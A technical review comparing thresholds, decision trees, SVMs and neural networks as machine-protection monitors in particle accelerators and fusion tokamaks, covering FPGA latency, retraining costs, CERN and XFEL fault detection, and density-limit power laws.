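Very small processors may be too slow for a network of any useful size. *Real-time Neural Networks Implementation Proposal for Microcontrollers* (2020) used a formula fitted to its timings to estimate 1.3 seconds for a network with 100 neurons. A monitor that must decide 50 times a second would have to make 65 decisions in that time.

### Neural networks in microseconds

When a monitor must respond within microseconds, engineers use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that can do thousands of operations at once and whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026) explains that decision trees suit FPGAs well because they need only comparisons, simple logic and additions, while neural networks depend on matrix multiplication and tend to use up the chip's scarce multiplier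 blocks. Checking a tree's conditions one after another is slow, so designers have the chip check them all at the same time and then select the leaf that matches the results.

In *Machine-Learning-Based Waveform Discrimination in the Front-End Electronics of the Belle II*, Lai, Koga and colleagues (2026) ran four decision trees, each at most four questions deep, on an old FPGA at a Japanese particle detector. The trees separate real signals from electrical noise in two clock cycles, or 15.7 nanoseconds. Simple neural networks took longer, used more of the chip and had an AUC about 5–10% lower.

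In a boosted-tree model, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. *FQTree* (Que, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports boosted-tree designs that run in 1.1 to 4.0 nanoseconds. One of them, which identifies particle jets, uses about 1/58 of the logic of a 2020 design and is slightly more accurate.

For a plant that needs an answer within a millisecond, however, the advantage of trees over networks has little value. A neural network for plasma shapes at an American fusion experiment already ran in 810 to 940 microseconds on a laptop, in a slow programming language, according to *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U* (2022). Shi, Ogrenci and colleagues (2023), in *ML-based Real-Time Control at the Edge*, needed 1.74 milliseconds on average to identify the source of beam losses in an accelerator, against a limit of 3 milliseconds. Newer networks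 are much faster:

- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Latency Beam-Background Suppression for the BESIII Trigger System Using Machine Learning*, estimate 35 nanoseconds for a network with 48 yes-or-no inputs at a Chinese collider.
- *APEIRON* (2026) reports a measured 147 nanoseconds for a network that helps to select events at CERN's NA62 experiment.
- Dave, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D*, put a network with 41,100 multiplications on an FPGA at the DIII-D fusion experiment. Their design software gives 5.28 microseconds.

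| Model | Source | Time per decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Que and colleagues | 1.1–4.0 ns | Design software, after circuit layout |
| Four boosted trees | Lai and colleagues | 15.7 ns | Clock cycles of installed circuit |
| Neural network | Zhang and colleagues | 35 ns | Design software, before layout |
| Neural network | *APEIRON* | 147 ns | Measurement |
| Neural network | Dave and colleagues | 5,280 ns | Design software, before layout |

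These times come from different tasks and chips, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most of the systems also select or clean up data, where an error would lose a measurement rather than wreck a machine. Still, the times show that some neural networks are fast enough to protect some fast plants. The LHC had almost 300 microseconds to remove its beam, and one predictor for fusion plasmas takes about 200 microseconds.

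The choice of hardware can matter more than the choice of model. *DECADE* (2025) reports that a set of boosted trees takes 150 microseconds to run on an ordinary processor and an estimated 8 nanoseconds on an FPGA. Trees are not always the smaller option. The boosted trees that Zhang and colleagues tried, with up to 220 rounds of boosting, needed more storage and more operations than their network.

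Other delays can be longer than the model's computing time. The network at DIII-D needs 48 microseconds of measurements for each decision, nine times as long as computing the answer takes, and ordinary software between the sensors and the chip delivers the data in batches. At MAST-U, a British fusion experiment, engineers found a standard interface for running networks too slow and its timing too variable for plasma control, so they wrote their own. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports that passing messages through the new software took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases. A safety margin also has to cover the slowest 1%. Fixed circuits on an FPGA have an advantage here because they take the same number of clock cycles every time.

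### Data, retraining and review

Computing is a small part of the cost of running a monitor for years. Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, write that few learned models for accelerators have been deployed and even fewer have stayed in long-term use. They blame drift, the gradual or sudden change in a machine's data as parts age, surroundings change and operators adjust settings. A model trained on last year's data may no longer fit the machine, and someone then has to notice the errors, collect new data, retrain the model and test it again.

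This work grows with the number of beam settings. At the Spallation Neutron Source, a network trained for one setting may fail at another, so the researchers also trained a single network that received the setting as an input. It caught 33% of errant pulses across eight settings, compared with 24% for networks without that input. Its detection rate still ranged from 21% to 40% depending on the setting, so an operator would need test data for every setting in use. Even the first set of data can be hard to collect. Lai and colleagues needed a special run because the Belle II detector does not normally store the full signals they used.

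At DIII-D, operators can load new weights into the network without rebuilding the circuit. This saves hours of engineering work, but new weights create a new decision rule, so the old test results no longer apply. Operators need a firm procedure for approving changes, especially when a monitor is easy to change.

Simple rules also need revising, because they can become less accurate over time. At the Chinese collider, the established trigger (the logic that decides which events to record) accepted 15% of the unwanted background in one set of data from 2009. In a corresponding set from 2026, at a higher collision energy, it accepted 61% and also missed more of the events that physicists wanted. An engineer can often see which threshold to change in a simple rule, whereas a network usually needs retraining.

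Documentation and staff also cost money. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a working group of power engineers, covers data management, field testing, user training and redundancy in case of failure. A fixed threshold needs most of these too, but it has no training data to document and no training process to repeat.

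Simple models may also be cheaper to approve, as people often argue, because a reviewer can read a four-question tree in minutes and cannot read a network at all. Lai, Que, Zhang and their respective colleagues counted logic blocks and nanoseconds, but none of them recorded how many hours a reviewer spent on a tree and on a network for the same task. Approval requirements also differ between industries, and some, such as testing the sensors and valves, cost the same whichever model is used.

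Simple models can also become hard to review when there are many of them. Belle II uses 96 separate models for different channels and parts of the detector, each with four trees of up to 16 leaves. At ten minutes per leaf, a reviewer would need less than three hours for one tree but about 1,000 hours for all 384. The reviewer would also have to consider each model's four trees together, because each decision depends on their sum.

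The reviewer also has to check the version that runs on the chip. Engineers store thresholds with fewer digits to save space. Que and colleagues note that a small rounding error can send a reading down a different branch and change the output abruptly. Lai and colleagues found that rounding changed the AUC by less than 1% in all 96 models. That average would not be enough for a safety monitor, so the reviewer would have to test readings close to each threshold.

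## Thresholds and learned models in particle accelerators

CERN researchers have combined learned models with thresholds in two ways. In one study, they trained neural networks, worked out which measurement the networks relied on, and set a threshold on that measurement alone. In another, they kept an existing set of thresholds and added a learned model to catch the faults the thresholds missed.

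In *Explainable machine learning for breakdown prediction in high gradient rf cavities*, Obermair, Cartier-Michaud and colleagues (2022) tried to predict electrical breakdowns in copper cavities for the Compact Linear Collider, which CERN has proposed but not built. A cavity is a metal chamber in which radio waves accelerate particles. Stronger fields allow a shorter machine, and the design calls for 100 million volts per metre. At that strength, a tiny bump on the copper can concentrate the field until electrons stream out and an arc forms. The arc reflects the incoming power and can leave a crater, whose edges make another breakdown more likely.

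### The test stand and its data

CERN's XBOX2 test stand sent 50 pulses of radio waves a second through one cavity, without a particle beam. Detectors at both ends measured the current of electrons from the copper. This current was about 1 milliampere in normal operation and hundreds of milliamperes in a breakdown, so a threshold separated the two well. After each breakdown the stand stopped for a few seconds, then returned to full power in less than a minute.

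That threshold detects an arc only after it has formed. Obermair and colleagues tried to predict it one pulse earlier, 20 milliseconds ahead, with two kinds of data from six months of 2018:

- **Slow readings.** The stand saved 30 single values, such as pressures and temperatures, every 1.5 seconds.
- **Waveforms.** It also saved six signals from one pulse a minute, each signal 2 microseconds long. At a breakdown it saved that pulse and the two before it.

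They kept only periods with stable settings, which left 124,505 healthy events and 479 breakdowns. The electron threshold supplied the labels. The paper counts 229 primary breakdowns and 250 follow-up breakdowns, which came less than a minute after another one. (Its run-by-run table adds up to 219 and 260.)

The researchers compared eight models. The k-nearest-neighbours method gives an event the majority label of the five most similar past events. The support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary between healthy and dangerous events, and the random forest combines 500 decision trees. The other five models were neural networks with about 5,000 to 510,000 weights. Because healthy events were common, they used only about 3,100 of them and gave breakdowns extra weight. They kept one run, with 41 primary and 38 follow-up breakdowns, for the final test.

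| Test AUC (%) | Primary, slow readings | Follow-up, slow readings | Primary, waveforms | Follow-up, waveforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 63.1 | 92.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| SVM | 73.8 | 97.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Random forest | 82.5 | 96.5 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| Time-CNN | 48.1 | 87.6 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| FCN | 81.0 | 97.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 |
| FCN with dropout | 81.7 | 97.3 | 54.0 | 83.7 |
| Inception | 82.9 | 98.6 | 49.9 | 90.5 |
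| ResNet | 80.4 | 98.0 | 53.5 | 89.9 |

For primary breakdowns, the researchers preferred ResNet, although the random forest had a higher test score. In earlier rounds of training on four groups of runs and checking on a fifth, ResNet averaged 87.9% (standard deviation 7.2 points) and the forest averaged 81.0% (standard deviation 16.7 points), so the forest's performance depended much more on the runs. The test scores cannot show which model is better, because with 41 breakdowns the standard error of an AUC near 82% is about four points, twice the gap between the two models.

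A model may score highly on follow-up breakdowns only by detecting that a breakdown has just happened, because pressure stays high for several minutes afterward and the stand is still returning to full power. A timer that raised an alarm for one minute after each breakdown would catch every follow-up breakdown by definition. The study did not include such a timer among its eight models, so it does not show how much the networks improve on one.

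### How SHAP led to a pressure threshold

To find out which inputs the networks relied on, Obermair and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a post hoc method that divides a model's output for one event among its inputs:

g(X) = φ₀ + Σ φₘₙxₘₙ

X is the event, and g approximates the model's output for it. φ₀ is the output for reference inputs, and φₘₙ is the contribution of measurement m at time n. In the standard form of SHAP, xₘₙ is 1 if the model receives the actual value of that measurement and 0 if it receives the reference value. When every xₘₙ is 1, φ₀ and the contributions add up to the model's output.

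The contributions follow a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose a model puts the chance of a breakdown at 10% with reference values for pressure and temperature. The actual pressure alone raises it to 50%, the actual temperature alone to 20%, and both together to 80%. Pressure adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 50 points. Temperature adds 10 or 30 points, for a contribution of 20. The starting 10% plus the two contributions equals the model's prediction of 80%.

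The cavity models took 30 readings at each of three times, giving 90 inputs that can be switched on and off in more than 10²⁷ combinations. The researchers therefore estimated each input's contribution with a faster approximation that works backwards through the network, layer by layer. Across many events, one pressure reading mattered far more for primary breakdowns than any other input.

A large SHAP value shows only that the network uses an input, and that use could reflect an accident of the data, so the researchers checked the pressure records. They had expected the pressure to peak after the arc, but the highest reading occurred as much as a few seconds before the recorded breakdown. Pumps far from the cavity registered a smaller and later rise, which is consistent with the gas coming from the cavity. One possible explanation is that defects in the copper move to the surface, where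 freshly exposed metal releases gas and may then start an arc.

A timing error in the records could produce the same pattern. To check for one, the researchers compared the pressure with a signal the models had not used, which showed when the stand had stopped. In the run they examined, the pressure always began to rise before the stop. But the stand saved these readings only once every 1.5 seconds, or 75 pulses, and the arc could have happened at any of those pulses, so part of the rise may have followed the arc.

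The resulting rule needs neither SHAP nor a network:

trip if pressure > 1.1 × normal pressure

### Three hours of testing

Obermair and colleagues tested the threshold for three hours on a similar cavity at another test stand, XBOX3. They reasoned that if rising pressure meant an arc was developing, a short stop would only delay the arc. They therefore let the monitor trip, reset it after a few seconds and waited to see whether a breakdown followed. A pressure trip came before two of the five primary breakdowns that occurred.

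Two out of five is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The paper does not report how many trips were not followed by a breakdown, so the false-trip rate is unknown. Restarting a cavity might also cause breakdowns. Stopping the stand at random times would have shown how many breakdowns follow any restart. The trial could not show whether a trip prevents a breakdown, because the researchers deliberately turned the power back on.

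A pressure limit only 10% above normal would also keep the cavity off for minutes after a breakdown, because the pressure stays high for that long. The researchers had to lift the limit temporarily to restart. An operator who did the same would have no pressure protection when follow-up breakdowns are most likely.

Its main advantage is speed. The stand checks the pressure 600 times a second, or 12 times per pulse. Without optimization, the networks took 18 milliseconds to make a prediction from slow readings and 27 milliseconds from waveforms. Pulses come 20 milliseconds apart, so a warning from the waveforms would have arrived too late for the next pulse.

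Even an accurate warning may be of little use in a machine with one cavity. Obermair and colleagues point out that an unnecessary stop there can lose as much running time as a breakdown. A justified stop loses the same amount, so its only benefit is preventing the wear from another crater. In a collider with many cavities, operators could switch from the suspect cavity to a spare, so false trips would lose much less running time.

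The researchers called for more experiments and said a system for recording pressure at higher resolution was in development. Obermair's thesis tested how well explanations help people recognize faults, with 73 participants, and also returned to the 2018 data. Its summary focuses on the waveforms, where small fluctuations in the electron signal preceded follow-up breakdowns, and does not report another trial of the threshold. *Fundamentals of Vacuum Breakdown in High-Field Systems* (2025) cites the study, but a longer trial does not seem to have been published, so the pressure threshold remains a promising hypothesis that has not been proven as a monitor.

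### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. Her claim was strongest for data whose features already have a clear meaning. Pressures and temperatures are features of this kind, unlike the individual points of a waveform.

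The cavity results show the same pattern. With slow readings, the random forest scored 82.5% on primary breakdowns and 96.5% on follow-up breakdowns, close to the best network's 82.9% and 98.6%. With waveforms, it scored 73.0% on follow-up breakdowns, 18 points below the best network.

This supports Rudin only indirectly, because a forest of 500 trees is too large for a person to interpret. None of the eight models was interpretable, and the paper gives no AUC for the pressure threshold. Running the threshold on the 2018 records, or training a four-question decision tree on the same readings, would have allowed a direct comparison.

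The waveform comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage, because they received about 9,600 raw values per event. An engineer who wanted a readable model would first reduce these to a few features, such as how much the electron signal fluctuates on its rising edge, where the SHAP values were high. Obermair and colleagues left this for future work. Until someone tries it, the 18-point gap measures how far the older methods fall behind on raw signals, which may be more than an interpretable model would fall behind with prepared features.

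Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, explained why accurate simple models may be common. For many datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate. The larger this group of models, called the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. They suggest a quick check before searching for a simple model. If very different learning methods have similar accuracy, the set is probably large.

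By this check, follow-up breakdowns with slow readings are the most promising case for a simple model, because all eight scores lie between 87.6% and 98.6%. Follow-up breakdowns with waveforms are less promising, with scores from 58.7% to 91.1%. The scores for primary breakdowns with waveforms are also similar to each other, but they are near 50%, which means only that all the models failed.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on which models a learning program may choose. Whether the restriction reduces accuracy depends on the problem, so an engineer cannot assume that an accurate interpretable model exists. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree about many individual cases. Two safety monitors that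 each miss 10% of faults may therefore miss different ones, and one of them may miss the faults that wreck the machine.

### Adding a learned model to existing thresholds

That kind of disagreement can also be useful. In *Machine Learning with a Hybrid Model for Monitoring of the Protection Systems*, Obermair, Maciejewski and colleagues combined two imperfect checks on the LHC's quench heaters, which are metal strips on the outside of the magnet coils. When part of a magnet quenches, the heaters warm much of the coil within tens of milliseconds, spreading the stored energy so that it does not burn a hole in one spot. Each of the 1,232 main dipole magnets, which bend the beam, has eight heater circuits, four of them spares. A faulty heater can damage the magnet it is supposed to protect, and replacing a magnet can stop the LHC for up to three months.

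After a quench, a program checks how the heaters discharged before operators can power the magnet again. It calculates the following features:

- the voltage at the start and end of the discharge
- how quickly the voltage and current decay
- the resistance of the heater strips at the start
- the difference from a reference discharge of the same circuit

Experts set a minimum and a maximum for each feature. If a value is outside its limits, the program reports a fault, and an expert has several hours to examine the record. A false alarm therefore takes up some of the expert's time but little of the accelerator's running time.

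The researchers gave the same features to an SVM. Its boundary is where

h(x) = w·φ(x) + b = 0

Here x is the list of features, φ transforms them so that the boundary can curve, and w and b are fitted numbers. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ

Keeping ‖w‖ small leaves a wide gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Each ξ measures how far an example falls on the wrong side of its margin, and C sets the penalty for such errors. The transformation φ makes the result depend on how similar a discharge is to past ones, so the SVM has no short rule that an expert could read.

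The combined monitor classifies a discharge as healthy only if both the thresholds and the SVM do, so either one can raise an alarm (a one-out-of-two arrangement). Because the SVM cannot cancel an alarm from the thresholds, an error in this opaque model cannot weaken the existing protection and at worst creates extra work for the experts.

Experts labelled 3,246 discharges from the LHC's second period of operation and marked even small deviations as faults. They found 3,130 healthy discharges and 116 faulty ones. The counts below follow from the published rates, rounded to whole discharges. (The paper treats "healthy" as the positive result, so its "false positives" are missed faults.)

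| Method | Faults caught (of 116) | False alarms (of 3,130) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 99 | 3 |
| Thresholds, rebuilt in Python | 107 | 22 |
| SVM alone | 101 | 28 |
| Rebuilt thresholds with SVM | 113 | 34 |

The combination caught 14 more faults than the existing program and raised about 31 more false alarms. Those extra checks are a small burden, since they are spread over several years and one damaged magnet can cause a three-month delay. Only part of the improvement came from the SVM. The rebuilt thresholds calculate some features slightly differently, which alone caught eight more faults and caused 19 more false alarms. Adding the SVM caught another six faults and caused 12 more false alarms.

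The two methods worked well together because they mostly missed different faults. The rebuilt thresholds missed 9 faults and the SVM missed 15, but only 3 faults were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, about 1 fault would have been missed by both, so some faults were probably hard for either method to detect.

These results may be too optimistic. The paper describes tuning the SVM on training data but does not describe a separate test set. The 116 faulty discharges also came from only 68 magnets. If discharges from the same magnet appeared in both training and testing, the SVM could have recognized that magnet's fault without being able to detect a new fault.

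In use, experts check each alarm, and the SVM learns from their judgments. They do not check discharges that the monitor labels healthy, so they discover a missed fault only if another protection system acts or something breaks. The SVM therefore learns quickly from false alarms but hardly ever from missed faults, and over time it could become biased toward labelling discharges healthy. Experts could guard against this by also checking a random sample of the discharges labelled healthy.

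### Finding damaged magnets from their voltages

Obermair's thesis also describes a method that is interpretable from the start, and Obermair, Apollonio and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection in the LHC Main Dipole Circuits*, published the results. When a magnet quenches or its circuit has another fault, the LHC shuts the circuit down and records the voltage across each of its 154 magnets. The researchers split the voltages from 699 shutdowns into their frequencies, which gave 215,292 spectra. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of measurements V as a product of two smaller tables:

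V ≈ WH

Each column of W is a typical spectrum, and H gives the amount of each one to add to reproduce a measurement. W and H contain no negative numbers, so the spectra cannot cancel each other. An expert can therefore look at each spectrum separately and consider what produced it.

Seven patterns were enough. The researchers traced one at 150 hertz to the measuring electronics and several at low frequencies to disturbances from the quenching magnet, but could not fully explain one at 66 hertz. The seventh covered a wide range of frequencies, which corresponds to a sudden voltage spike. Such spikes are a known sign of an intermittent short circuit in quench heaters.

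A shutdown is unusual if the seven patterns reproduce it badly. Among 542 shutdowns with at most one quench, four had a p-value (the chance of an error at least that large in a normal shutdown) below 1%. This is weak evidence by itself, because about five of 542 normal shutdowns should fall below 1% by chance. But one of the four had a p-value of about 1 in 10 billion, and the spike pattern gave stronger evidence for three of them. It usually measured about 1 millivolt, but in these three magnets it reached 80, 210 and 240 millivolts. A search of the remaining shutdowns found a fifth magnet, where the spike pattern reached 1,200 millivolts.

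Five magnets behaved abnormally, and four of them had the spike pattern, which is why the thesis mentions five suspect magnets in one place and four in another. CERN had already replaced one of the four after it developed a short circuit. The fifth had an unusually strong low-frequency disturbance, which the researchers do not associate with a fault.

The replaced magnet is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. Its short circuit developed during the same shutdown in which the method detected the spike, so the method did not predict the fault. The researchers recommended further measurements and new measuring electronics for the other three magnets with the spike pattern, in case the spikes were measurement errors. Those checks would show whether the pattern can reveal unknown damage. If it can, the operator could monitor future shutdowns with a threshold on this pattern alone.

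### Fewer false alarms at the European XFEL

The quench detector at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, raises too many false alarms, the opposite problem from the LHC's heater check. The machine accelerates electrons with about 800 superconducting cavities. An undetected quench can heat a cavity enough to disturb its helium cooling and stop operation for up to 24 hours. The existing detector calculates each cavity's quality factor, a measure of how slowly the cavity loses energy, and compares it with its average over the previous 100 pulses. A sudden drop triggers an alarm, but digital glitches and deliberate changes in a cavity's tuning can cause a similar drop.

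Boukela, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Stage Machine Learning-Aided Approach for Quench Identification at the European XFEL*, first check whether a cavity obeys its known physical equations. They calculate a residual r, which should stay near zero in a healthy cavity, and average it over the last K samples. The test value is

λ = K r̄² / (2v)

where r̄ is the average and v is the normal variance. An average of 0.3 with a variance of 1 gives 0.45 over 10 samples and 4.5 over 100, so a small but lasting deviation stands out while random noise averages away. Engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the statistics of λ determine the threshold.

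This test detects faults but does not identify quenches. For that, the researchers compare the sequence of λ values with two typical examples, one from an early quench in the pulse and one from a late one. They chose the examples automatically from 76 quenches in 2021. An expert can look at both examples and see which one a new event resembles.

The test used 354 faults from 2022, of which 87 were quenches. Events were compared with the examples either point by point or by stretching time to line up similar shapes. The counts for the new methods were calculated from the published rates.

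| Method | Quenches caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 267) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector | 81 | 54 | 86% |
| Point-by-point comparison | 83 | 19 | 94% |
| Time-stretching comparison | 81 | 11 | 94% |

The main gain was in false alarms, which fell by about two-thirds with the point-by-point comparison and by four-fifths with time stretching. Some of the existing detector's false alarms came from a software bug at one station, so fixing the bug would narrow the gap. The test covered only events that the physical check had already flagged, so a quench that this check missed would not count against the new method.

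Some of the missed quenches coincided with a change in the beam, which the calculation did not yet include. The time-stretching method also missed a quench that fell between its early and late examples. A third example might fix that case, and an expert could see why it was needed.

In 2024 the method still ran once a day on saved records. Boukela and colleagues had begun work on an FPGA version and considered the point-by-point comparison more suitable for live use than time stretching. The point-by-point comparison can run while a pulse is still under way, and its computing time doubles when the signal length doubles, whereas time stretching takes four times as long.

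## Power-law boundaries and random forests in fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. An electric current through the plasma, often around a million amperes, helps confine it. In a disruption, the confinement fails and the plasma releases its energy into the machine. A tokamak can't safely dump its plasma the way the LHC could send its beam into a block of graphite, so a monitor has to give enough warning to steer the plasma away from a disruption or make the disruption less harmful.

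### How much warning a tokamak needs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* that, during a disruption in present machines, the plasma loses its heat in about a millisecond and its current then dies away over a few to several hundred milliseconds. Larger machines will have more energy to lose. In *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests*, Tinguely, Montes and colleagues (2019) expect tens or hundreds of megajoules in ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, and in SPARC, a smaller American one. The heat can melt the wall, and the collapsing current puts large forces on the vessel. The current's collapse can also accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, which can damage whatever they hit.

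If the warning comes early, the control system can keep the plasma running by changing its heating, shape or current. At DIII-D, redirecting the microwave heating takes around 200 milliseconds to have an effect. With less time, the only option is mitigation, in which valves inject a large amount of gas or a gun fires frozen pellets, so that the plasma radiates its energy over the whole wall instead of burning one spot. ITER's mitigation system needs 30 milliseconds of warning, and the one at EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, needs 15.

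Mitigation ends the discharge (one run of the plasma) and adds wear to the machine, but a missed disruption is worse. Maris, Rea and colleagues write in *Correlation of the L-mode density limit with edge collisionality* (2024) that even one unmitigated disruption a month could make a fusion power plant uneconomical. They take a detection rate of at least 95% as the requirement for ITER and later power plants.

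### The density limit

Operators want a dense plasma because fusion power rises with the square of the density. Above some density, however, the edge of the plasma suddenly cools. A plasma in H-mode, a state in which it holds its heat well, then drops back to the ordinary L-mode. In L-mode the current shrinks toward the hot centre until the plasma becomes unstable and disrupts. Since 1988 physicists have estimated the limit with Greenwald's rule:

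n = I / (πa²)

Here n is the highest density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, I is the current in millions of amperes and a is the radius of the plasma's cross-section in metres. A current of 1 million amperes and a radius of 0.5 metres give a limit of 1.27. The rule is easy to apply, but real limits can differ from it by 50% or more.

Maris and colleagues looked for a more accurate rule that would still fit on one line. The two most useful quantities were measured near the plasma's edge. Collisionality, ν, is how often particles collide relative to how quickly they travel around the ring. It rises with density and falls with the square of temperature. Beta, β, is the plasma's pressure divided by the pressure of the magnetic field.

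### From a straight line to a power law

The researchers took the logarithm of each quantity and trained a linear SVM to find a straight boundary between stable plasmas and those approaching the limit. The SVM for the LHC's quench heaters used a transformation that left no readable rule. Here the only transformation is the logarithm, which is easy to undo. With two quantities, the boundary is

w₁ log ν + w₂ log β + b = 0

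where w₁, w₂ and b are the fitted numbers. Solving for log ν gives

log ν = −b/w₁ − (w₂/w₁) log β

and raising 10 to the power of each side gives

ν = 10^(−b/w₁) × β^(−w₂/w₁)

Suppose that the training produces w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.82 and b = −0.954. The exponent is then −0.41 and the coefficient is 10^0.477, or 3.0, so the monitor raises an alarm if

ν > 3.0 β^(−0.41)

Maris and colleagues found this boundary. The limit on ν is 51 at a β of 0.001 and 20 at a β of 0.01, so a plasma with a ν of 30 is on the safe side at the lower β but on the dangerous side at the higher one. An engineer makes the alarm more sensitive by lowering the coefficient and keeping the exponent fixed.

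An expert can also check the rule against the physics. The rule limits n^1.4/T^1.6, where n is density and T is temperature, so a denser edge brings the plasma closer to the limit and a hotter edge moves it away, as expected from the sequence of events before a disruption. However, a single power law cannot describe a risk that rises at both high and low values of a quantity, and it cannot use quantities that may be negative, such as the plasma's vertical displacement.

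### How the power law compares with flexible models

The 2024 database covers five tokamaks: ASDEX Upgrade in Germany, Alcator C-Mod and DIII-D in the United States, TCV in Switzerland and EAST in China. It contains 214 discharges that reached the density limit in L-mode and 4,572 stable ones. EAST had no suitable edge measurements, which left 153 density-limit discharges and 3,369 stable ones for the main analysis. The researchers held back a fifth of the discharges for testing. An alarm counted only if the score stayed above the threshold for two consecutive steps of 10 milliseconds and the alarm came more than 30 milliseconds before the final instability.

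The table shows the share of stable discharges with a false alarm when each model catches 95% of the density limits.

| Model | Whole-plasma readings | Edge readings | Edge ratios (such as ν and β) | Edge ratios, trained without DIII-D and tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 18.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Random forest | 15.2% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 10.3% |
| Power law from SVM | 24.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
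| Power law from regression | 46.5% | 53.8% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Greenwald limit | 46.1% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 53.3% |

The choice of measurements mattered more than the choice of model. With whole-plasma measurements such as average density and heating power, the network and the forest beat the power law, but all three raised far too many false alarms. With density and temperature at the edge, the three performed almost equally. This is the strongest evidence so far for Rudin's claim that simple models can match opaque ones when the features are meaningful. The test set had only about 31 density-limit events, though, so each model's threshold depended on a few discharges.

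The regression row shows that a readable formula can still be a bad monitor. A monitor needs the boundary between stable and endangered plasmas, which the SVM fits, whereas regression fits the density just before the limit. With edge readings, training on the boundary instead cut the false-alarm rate from 53.8% to 1.6%.

In one DIII-D discharge, the new rule raised an alarm about a second before the disruption, although the density never reached the Greenwald limit. On C-Mod, its false alarms came most often during brief periods of H-mode. A 2025 revision by Maris and colleagues changed the coefficient from 3.0 to 3.5 and left the false-alarm rate at 2.3%.

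Even a 2.3% false-alarm rate could be too high for a power plant, because the rate is per discharge and each stable discharge supplied only about 1.8 seconds of data. At that rate, a long discharge would have a false alarm about every 80 seconds. False alarms would probably be rarer than that, because a hot reactor plasma should stay further from the limit.

### A broader test with more false alarms

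In *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit*, Maris, Rea and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 243 density limits in L-mode, 82 in H-mode and 4,359 stable discharges. They replaced EAST with JET, a tokamak in Britain. From six candidate ratios, the search selected collisionality first, beta second and the safety factor q third (q describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist around the ring). Adding more ratios, including two related to radiation, brought no improvement.

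The researchers then tested the product νβq, which an existing theory of turbulence at the plasma's edge had linked to a sudden loss of heat. It did as well as the best of the fitted power laws, even though its exponents came from theory.

| Rule | AUC | False alarms at 90% detection | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald limit | 91.8% | 22.2% | 27.0% |
| νβq | 96.5% | 8.6% | 16.6% |

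The new rule is clearly better than Greenwald's, but at the detection rate ITER requires, it would stop one stable discharge in six. Maris (2024), in slides also titled *Correlation of the L-mode density limit with edge collisionality*, described a false-alarm rate of about 13% for a single instability as an impediment for ITER. The 2026 false-alarm rate is higher than the earlier study's 2.3% partly because the new data includes H-mode, where many of the remaining errors occur. The 2026 study compares its rules only with one another and with the Greenwald limit, so it does not show whether a forest or a neural network would do better on the harder data.

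The two rules also lead to different conclusions about future machines. ITER's planned density is 85% of the Greenwald limit, a level at which present machines have reached their density limits. But its edge should be hot enough to keep νβq far below the danger zone. If that is right, ITER could run at a higher density than planned, though Maris and colleagues advise caution because no machine has operated in that range.

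The earlier study suggests that a reactor may need this monitor only while its current is rising or falling, when the edge is cooler. The 2026 study left out those phases, so its error rates do not cover the periods when the monitor would matter most. Power plants will also have trouble measuring the edge. Present machines measure its density and temperature with Thomson scattering, which uses scattered laser light. This requires large windows, which take up wall space that a power plant needs for producing tritium fuel.

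### The random forest at DIII-D and EAST

A density-limit rule gives no warning of a disruption that starts with a control fault or with metal from the wall. Rea, Montes and colleagues (2021), in *Disruption Prevention Via Interpretable Data-Driven Algorithms On DIII-D And EAST*, describe a random forest that covers many causes at once. Its training data consisted of thousands of discharges and did not state why each disruption happened. The version at EAST uses nine features:

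- density as a fraction of the Greenwald limit
- the voltage that drives the current
- the difference between the actual and the programmed current
- the difference between the actual and the programmed height of the plasma
- how strongly the current is concentrated in the centre
- the safety factor near the edge
- stored energy
- normalized pressure
- how elongated the cross-section is

The newer version at DIII-D adds peaking factors, which compare temperature, density or radiation in one region of the plasma with the average over a larger one. Each tree outputs 0 for safe or 1 for disruptive, and the average output is called the disruptivity.

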